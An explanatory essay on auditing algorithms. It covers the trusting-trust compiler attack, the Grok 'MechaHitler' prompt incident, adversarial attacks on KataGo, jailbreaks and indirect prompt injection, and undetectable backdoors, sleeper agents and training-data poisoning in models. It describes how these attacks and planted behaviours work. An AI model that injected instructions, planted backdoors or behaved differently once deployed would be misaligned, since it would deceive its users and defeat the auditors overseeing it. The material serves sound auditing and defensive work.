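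There may be fewer such clues in future. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version of its code, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the rewrite "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving a model based on Grok to rank posts by predicted engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk also promised monthly releases with notes for developers. More frequent releases would help auditors keep up to date, but the code will contain fewer rules for them to read. People can still try to manipulate the feed by influencing what the model predicts.

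Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that transparency should concern an algorithm's external behaviour rather than its source code, just as society judges people by their conduct without inspecting their neurons. His argument fits the new version of X better than the old one, where a reader of the code could find a fourfold bonus for paying accounts. Rahwan objects to source code inspection as the only means of regulation, and he is clearly right about that.

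### Source code and the program that runs

The difficulty so far has been missing material, but an auditor who has the complete source code can still be deceived. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run.

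Thompson built the attack from two harmless observations. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, including any extra text placed in it. A compiler can also keep behavior that its source code no longer spells out. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next one. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab, Thompson first had to write in the source that the symbol stood for character number 11. After building a compiler from that source, he could replace the number with the symbol itself, because the new compiler already translated the symbol to 11.

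The attack uses the same trick to hide a way into the system:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. The attacker therefore adds another change, which recognises when the compiler is translating its own source and inserts both changes again.
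3. The attacker builds the compiler once from the altered source, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who builds a new compiler with the installed one gets a compromised compiler, which then produces a compromised login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutinizing source code makes untrusted code safe. He added that the same attack could be placed at a lower level, in an assembler or in the hardware's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

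Most outsiders could not carry out this attack because it requires tampering with the tools that build the software. But an auditor whose threat model includes a dishonest employee or supplier can't dismiss it. An auditor who has read only the source should state that in the report and should not present the finding as applying to the running program.

Even when a system is built as stated, auditors cannot learn everything they need from its code. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which Bekavac and Mayer cite, Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that source code alone rarely shows how a system reached a decision, because its behaviour also depends on inputs and operating conditions outside the code. If a line of code refuses loans to applicants who score below a threshold, an auditor cannot explain a particular refusal without knowing the applicant's score and the threshold on that day. Outsiders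 also cannot confirm that the disclosed code is the code that runs, a problem that technical proof of which system is running is meant to address.

Language models make decisions even harder to reconstruct. In X's code, Grok labels each post once and the system stores the label. If an auditor later runs Grok on the same post with the same instructions and weights, it may produce a different label, so the auditor also needs the stored one.

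Kroll still thinks complex systems can be understood. Someone decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and an auditor can ask for the assumptions and evidence behind that decision. He particularly recommends reading the software's tests alongside its code, because tests are often the most up-to-date record of what the developers expected. An auditor can also check whether any of the tests involves a hostile user, since without such a test the developers' confidence is based on ordinary use.

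### The instructions Grok received in July 2025

Grok is also a chatbot that replies to people on X. Its operator, xAI, instructs it in plain English through a system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before the user's message. In May 2025, after someone altered the prompt without authorisation and Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

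Two months later, Grok did something worse, which no one had foreseen from these published prompts. On 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People who read the prompts already had some grounds for concern. That morning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. But readers could not easily have predicted from that instruction that Grok would praise Hitler.

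xAI gave its own explanation in a statement that a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code that prepares the input for the chatbot. The update had the unintended effect of adding a set of old instructions to the prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the chatbot off on X. The company said that the underlying language model had not changed.

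After a series of experiments, xAI blamed three of the added lines, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted at the time. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

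Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company updated the public copy by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would help only if the automatic copy included text that other code adds later. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of the complete text the model receives in real conversations and compare it with the published file.

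Better publication might still not have been enough, because "Reply to the post just like a human" sounds harmless, and even xAI, with access to everything, had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible. The instruction to match a thread's tone is easier to fault if the reader imagines a hostile user, because anyone who can post in the thread can set its tone. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Musk making a similar point, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

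xAI had an interest in presenting the episode as an accident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links it to an instruction to be "politically incorrect" and places it within a series of prompt changes that moved Grok to the right. It also reports that on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. If this account is closer to the truth, outsiders could at least have seen the direction in which xAI was pushing Grok, though hardly how far it would go.

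### Whether publication helps attackers more than auditors

Publishing a system's criteria also informs people who want to abuse them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules or safety thresholds would let coordinated groups evade them. They left advice on gaming the system out of their paper, but much of the other commentary on X's 2025 code consists of blog posts by people trying to reverse-engineer the algorithm or help others reach a larger audience.

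Secrecy gives limited protection because attackers can experiment. A group can test whether blocks reduce someone's reach by blocking an account and watching what happens. If MITRE's record is right that people were exploiting the reputation flaw in March 2023, some of them probably started before Twitter published the code on the last day of that month. Publication allowed a developer with no connection to the company to identify the cause and complain publicly.

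In a since-deleted post that Willison reproduces, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the company left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

The risks and benefits of publication depend on which details the operator publishes. Disclosing that blocks lower an account's reach helps an attacker only a little, since most people could guess it, but a critic needs that fact to show that the target has no recourse. An exact threshold is more dangerous to publish, and the public gains little from knowing it. If a spammer knows that a filter removes every post with a spam score above 0.8, and can estimate the score, they can edit a post until it gets 0.79.

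A sensible compromise would be to publish the mechanisms and show auditors the thresholds, weights and unpublished prompts in confidence. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to some non-public data from the largest platforms. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in the relevant article that excludes it. Confidential access would also let auditors judge whether security justifies an omission, which only the operator can do now. The main drawback is that far fewer people would read the material, and the developer who spotted the reputation flaw would probably not have been among them.

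## Attacking a system that was built honestly

Reading the code can suggest where an attack might work, but someone still has to try it, even if the system was built honestly.

Researchers first studied such attacks closely in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph too faintly for a person to see, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, put it in a different category. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

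Let f(x) be the system's answer to an input x, and g(x) the right answer. Suppose the system answers x correctly. An adversarial example is then an input x′ that meets two conditions:

- no feature of x′ differs from the same feature of x by more than a small distance e
- f(x′) ≠ g(x′), so the new answer is wrong

The second condition matters because some small changes should change the answer. If a bank lends to anyone who earns at least £20,000, a rise in income from £19,999 to £20,000 should turn a refusal into an approval. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, therefore compares the classifier with a "ground truth" that supplies the right answers. An auditor needs a similar reference, such as people who look at the altered pictures and say what they show.

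### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above zero. Suppose it has 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.01. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.001. But if the attacker raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, all the changes push the same way:

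1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical movement (the standard deviation) is then only

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Suppose a lender uses this classifier and refuses an applicant who scores −0.6. The aligned changes raise the score to 0.4, and the applicant gets the loan. To reverse the refusal, random changes of the same size would have to move the score by about 19 times their typical amount, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁷⁸. An auditor could try a million random variations, see a refusal every time, and learn almost nothing about what an attacker could do.

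The attacker needs to know the sign of each weight. Someone with white-box access can read the signs directly. Someone who can only send queries and see the exact score can find them by changing one feature at a time, which takes 1,001 queries.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of adversarially altered ones. The changes were fairly large, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. In another experiment, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training it with two kinds of random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training it on adversarial examples cut the rate to 17.9%.

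The linear calculation shows how such failures can arise, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the neural networks it examined were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions the attack uses. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), a review of competing explanations, points to experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have the problem. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model is vulnerable just because it has many features, and has to attack it to find out.

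### A Go program that lost to a weak player

Adversarial inputs don't have to be small changes to ordinary ones. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. By 2022, KataGo, an open-source program built to win at Go, was far better than any human. An auditor who compared it with its stated aim, or tested it against the world's best players, would have found nothing wrong.

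Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but did not use its weights. Their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random settings and played older, weaker versions of KataGo before moving on to the latest one. It learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

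The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing whenever passing could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a completely different weakness. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

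The attack worked less often when KataGo searched more. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already well beyond human strength, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

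The attacker lost to human amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited either weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a patched version, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

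Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later patches and two other defences. One defence was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. The other was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. The researchers trained new attackers against each:

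| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions (version of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training of this kind (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same version, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

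All but one of these attacks were variations on the ring. In the exception, at the top of the table, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. An auditor who tested only the 4,096-visit setting with that attacker would have reported a robust system, although another attacker beat the same version fairly often at far higher settings. So the auditor needs to test the settings customers will use and try more than one attack.

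### Attacks on language models

Someone attacking a language model usually writes a new input instead of slightly altering an existing one. The two main kinds of attack differ in who carries them out.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Kumari's newspaper guide, *Explained*, describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between two things developers train a model to do: follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The model may answer a request that looks harmless enough, even though it would refuse the same request made openly.

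In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by putting instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of those emails may contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The assistant receives both the user's request and the email as text, and may not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

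Developers have built many defences against both. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of them, adapting their methods to each. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

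The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The attacker tries a batch of candidate inputs, scores the system's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used several versions of this process, including a search in which a language model suggested changes, and a competition with more than 500 people.

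Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against every type of defence. Two defences relied on wording, one by marking the text that the model should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after any outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors that screen for suspicious text, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

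One defence, MELON, depended partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge and 95% when the attacker had it. An auditor who tested only with an uninformed attacker would therefore have overstated the protection.

An audit that relies only on automated attacks can miss failures that people would find. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

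Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their results can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different tasks.

### Robustness of current models

Recent tests tend to measure how much effort an attack takes, which is often more informative than whether one exists. In the main government source, the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, rose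 from minutes to several hours. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

These gains do not protect a model equally against every kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's findings, the speaker attributed the improvement to companies' targeted investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests, but robustness varied a lot between subjects, companies and forms of access. An auditor should therefore not assume that a result for biology also holds for, say, fraud without testing it.

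In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year it tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but because of a configuration problem the Institute could not check how well the final version worked. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

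A July 2026 comparison by the non-profit FAR.AI, whose chief executive co-wrote both Go studies, shows how much models differ. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the group's researchers ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using techniques that were already public. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemical weapons.

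| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two models did much better, but the $14,200 is a lower limit only for this search. FAR.AI calls the test a floor rather than a ceiling, and someone with a better technique might succeed for less.

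OpenAI's current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came out after that comparison. OpenAI reports that it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and attempted attacks. This is encouraging, but comparing two models doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to break Astra. If the requests came from attacks on earlier models, the test also lacked an attacker who could adapt to Astra. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

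### Designing the test

An auditor planning an attack has to decide how much access the testers get, how much they may spend, whether they can adapt and when they stop. The table shows one possible plan for an email assistant, with illustrative numbers.

| Decision | Plan for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A stranger who can send the user emails and has read about the defence |
| Failure condition | The assistant sends any information to an address the user has not approved |
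| Access | Testers can read the defence's design and see its detector's scores |
| Budget | 300,000 automated queries and 200 hours of expert time |
| Type of attack | A public collection first, then automated and human attacks adapted to the defence |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out, or after 20 different confirmed failures |

The testers in this plan have more access than the stranger, which helps make up for their lack of time. An audit lasts weeks, but real attackers can keep trying for years. Attacks developed on an open system can also work on others, as they did on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The ring attack on KataGo beat two other Go programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games without further training. If a successful attack relied on the extra access, the auditor should say so and check whether the attack also works without it.

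Auditors need larger query budgets than they might expect. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single short string. The budget in the table would cover only one such run. An auditor with only 10,000 queries could not run this attack properly and should not list it among those the system withstood.

Fixed attacks are still worth running first because they need few resources, can be repeated on every new version, and can refute a claim of robustness without further testing. But a pass should only lead to the adaptive stage. If the operator repairs a fault during the audit, the testers need to search for new attacks rather than repeat the one that worked. The patched KataGo, for example, beat its old attacker every time but then often lost to a retrained one.

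The auditor should set a stopping rule before testing begins, to avoid the temptation to stop when the results look good or the client gets impatient. Continuing for a while after the first confirmed failure shows whether the testers have found an isolated failure or a whole class of failures. The report should also state how many queries or hours the first success took, so readers can compare that with the effort an attacker would be willing to make.

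Even if a determined attacker nearly always wins, such a test is useful when the auditor reports how much money, time and expertise it took to break the system, rather than only whether it broke. Far more people could carry out a $58 jailbreak than one that takes a team of experts several weeks.

Failures also differ in severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives each jailbreak scores from zero to three for how much the attacker gains, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The attacker's gain counts most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools does little extra harm. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet, but auditors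 could already record these four factors for each failure.

### Noticing that an attack was too weak

A system can survive a test because it is robust or because the testers were not very good. The results look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs other ways to tell them apart.

FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how easily a weak test could mislead an auditor. Of 1,000 attacks that its software assembled at random, 18 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the 500 attacks that experts helped to design. An auditor who tried only 50 of the random attacks would have had about a 40% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks, even though the model had hundreds.

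The simplest way to check an attack is to run it on a system that ought to fail, such as the same model with its defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. The auditor can also make the attack much easier. In the linear example, allowing each feature to change by 0.1 instead of 0.01 lets an attacker move the score by 10. If an attack program still can't change the decision for an applicant who scores −0.6, the program is faulty.

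The auditor should also check how the results change with more queries. If going from 5,000 to 10,000 queries doubles the number of successes, the test probably ended too early. An attack that uses the model's gradients should do better than random guessing. If it doesn't, the defence may have made the gradients useless without removing the weakness, in which case the testers need a method that doesn't rely on them.

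Sometimes an attack works but is graded incorrectly. Testers often use another model to decide whether a reply broke the rules, because 300,000 replies are too many for people to read. Nasr and colleagues warn that these graders can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. An auditor should also read a sample of the attacks graded as failures, because a grader that misses harmful replies would make the system appear safer than it is.

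### Letting the affected person choose the test

An operator who chooses the inputs for an audit of their own system has an obvious conflict of interest. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting the person with the strongest reason to find a fault choose them. The paper covers software whose results American prosecutors use as evidence, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant's DNA is in a mixed sample from a crime scene.

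Programs that analyse DNA samples can be accurate on average and useless in a particular case. Suppose a program analyses 10,000 samples, 100 of which contain DNA from five people, and it gets those 100 wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy is 99% overall but zero for a defendant whose case involves a five-person sample. Abebe and colleagues note that a review of the source code may not reveal error rates like these.

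Under their proposal, the defence picks groups of test samples that resemble the one in the case. If the sample contains DNA from two people and between 100 and 200 picograms of material, one group might consist of other two-person samples with a similar amount of DNA. Another might consist of two-person samples analysed with the same make of laboratory equipment. The defence also chooses how to measure performance and what counts as a pass. Formally, the program A passes if

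check(A, Q) = Pass for every group Q in the family F

where F contains all the groups that the defence has chosen. One bad group is enough for the program to fail, so good results elsewhere cannot hide it.

The word "adversarial" means something different here than in the Go and language model studies. The adversary is the defence lawyer, who looks for untampered DNA samples on which the program does badly. The same idea would suit many other audits. For the social network that reduces the reach of accounts many people block, the auditor could ask journalists who have been targeted by blocking campaigns to help choose the tests.

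A defence lawyer could abuse this freedom by choosing only samples the program is already known to fail on, or by asking for tests on so many narrow groups that no program could pass. Abebe and colleagues rely partly on the rules of evidence to prevent this, since a judge can exclude tests irrelevant to the case. An audit outside court has no judge, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as relevant.

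The rule for missing evidence is stricter than usual. If a relevant group contains too few samples to measure the program's performance with confidence, the program fails the check. A company that wants courts to accept its results on five-person samples must therefore test enough of them first.

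## Looking for behaviour planted in the system

The attacks on KataGo and on language models exploited unintended weaknesses. A backdoor is usually harder to find by attacking the model, because someone designed it to respond only to a secret trigger. A model with a backdoor can also pass an inspection and score as expected on ordinary inputs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on data it has held back. But the company has planted a backdoor and secretly sells advice to people the bank would refuse, telling them which small details of their application to change, such as the last few digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them.

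Some backdoors of this kind are easy to find. In the earlier example, the model approves every application for exactly £7,413, and an auditor can discover this by trying every whole number of pounds up to £50,000. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some settings, a cleverer company could plant a backdoor that no feasible test would find.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor here consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input very slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

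To make this precise, let A be a program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(clean model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time of A grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting that works like the length of a password. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and its verdict would tell the auditor nothing.

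Under this definition, someone with unlimited computing power could still detect the backdoor, but no auditor has that. The definition also implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as the clean one on ordinary data, since otherwise an accuracy test would distinguish them.

The strength of the guarantee that a backdoor can't be detected depends on the observer's access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues built one kind of backdoor that resists detection under black-box access and another that resists it under white-box access.

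### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update comes from them. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones.

The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the original model would. To tell the two models apart by sending queries, an auditor would have to find an input on which they differ, and finding even one requires forging a signature.

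This works for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's internals, so an auditor with white-box access might notice it. The auditor still could not produce an input that triggers it, which may make it hard to prove to a sceptical operator that the check does any harm. But the auditor would have good reason to ask why a lending model contains a signature check.

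### A backdoor that inspection cannot reveal

The white-box construction applies to a narrower class of models, those that learn from random features. Training draws random numbers to define a large set of features, then fits a weight for each one. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's decision with a small change to the input.

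An auditor can inspect the full model, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, and still be unable to tell that anything is wrong. The proof is again by reduction, which turns any successful detector into a way to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. In the main version, the problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding very short distances in such a grid seems to be hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rely on this. A variant for another simple type of neural network (a ReLU network with one hidden layer) relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in a large random network.

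| | Signature construction | Random-features construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the observer may use without detecting it | Queries | Queries, weights, training data and the random numbers |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or planted clique is hard for the variant |
| Effect of seeing a manipulated input | Does not help anyone make another | Lets the observer manipulate other inputs |

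An auditor has some hope of finding the secret pattern used in the random-features construction (last row), because the attacker adds the same pattern to every input. If one of the company's customers kept the original and altered versions of a loan application, an auditor could recover the pattern by subtracting one from the other.

The bank would need more than proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. As with Thompson's compiler, the tampering happens at a level the inspection doesn't reach. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company drew them honestly. Even this works only if the bank is buying just computing power. If it also pays the company to decide how to train the model, there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

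### The consequence for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, the result is a model in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient test can distinguish from the original. An efficient certification procedure that examines only the finished model therefore could not reliably approve the original and reject the backdoored version.

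This problem is more serious than the weak attacks discussed earlier, because without the key, a better attack program or a larger query budget would not help.

Certification can still work if the auditor changes how the operator uses the model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a procedure that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same answer, no matter who trained the model. But an attacker who knows how much noise will be added can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes to the input, and adding more noise makes the answers less accurate.

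### How far the theorems reach

The paper proves that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain models, not that every backdoor is undetectable, so its summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad. A careless attacker may leave plenty of evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by corrupting the training data are unlikely to meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can find traces of them.

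The theorems also don't show that any deployed model has a backdoor of this kind. The white-box result covers simple networks that keep their initial random features, whereas developers of modern networks usually go on to train all the weights. The paper calls the result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that further training. Michael Kim, one of the researchers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the backdoors would defeat even detection strategies nobody has developed yet. This is true of the models in the theorems, but whether it is true of a large chatbot is an open question.

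A hidden backdoor can also survive if a bank trains the model a little more on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at roughly the same size, so that standard further training (gradient descent) doesn't change it. An auditor should be suspicious of a network that training doesn't change, but would have to try training it to find out.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

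*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

The starting point is an old idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks for x + u, y − u, and then the sum of the two answers. The u cancels out, so the result should be x + y. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating this enough times with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains little, because the user never asks for x + y directly.

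The same approach works for a model if the right answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose a lender's correct credit limits lie close to a straight line when applicants' details change steadily in one direction. To find the limit for a suspicious applicant, the defender picks two random points on a line through that applicant. If the points are one and two steps away and the model gives limits of £4,000 and £5,000, the applicant's limit should be £3,000. The defender uses this figure even if the model gives £9,000 for that applicant. Repeating the process with other random points and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted answer.

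Adding noise to the input is weaker because it only tests points near the suspicious applicant. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers in that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The 2024 method queries the model at points spread across the whole range of inputs, where most answers must be good if the model is accurate on average. The defender can easily check that accuracy with a random sample.

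The drawback is that small errors grow. If the two answers in the example were £4,100 and £4,900, each only £100 out, the estimate would be £3,300. For linear patterns, the basic guarantee requires most of the model's errors to be smaller than the error allowed in the final estimate by a factor of 20 times the number of features. With 100 features, getting within £1,000 of the right answer would require a model that is usually accurate to within 50p. A refined version reduces this growth if the errors in the real-world data are random rather than malicious.

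Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomial patterns and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For these functions, they use the suspect model only to learn which combinations of features matter. They then re-estimate the importance of each combination from honest data, which yields a complete clean model.

All of these methods assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the right answers are close to one of the simple patterns. The researchers prove that no such method can beat training a new model in every case. If the right answers have no pattern, knowing a thousand of them does not help to predict the next. It is hard to see how a chatbot's replies could meet these conditions, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real systems.

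Removal also leaves an auditor unable to say whether there was a backdoor. A tax authority that only wants reliable decisions may not mind, but one deciding whether to hire the same supplier again would.

### Planted behaviour in language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published "Sleeper Agents", which made backdoors in language models a prominent safety concern. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that they trained models to be helpful during evaluation but to switch to harmful behaviour in a different context, such as when the system prompt gave a different year. An auditor could thoroughly test and approve such a model in December, and it could start misbehaving in January.

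According to *SilentCall* (2026), the planted behaviour persisted through the usual remedy, safety training, which developers use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study isn't evidence that models acquire such behaviour on their own. But it does show that an auditor should not accept later safety training as proof that a backdoor is gone.

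An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, because language models learn from huge amounts of public text and anyone can publish text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to attack.

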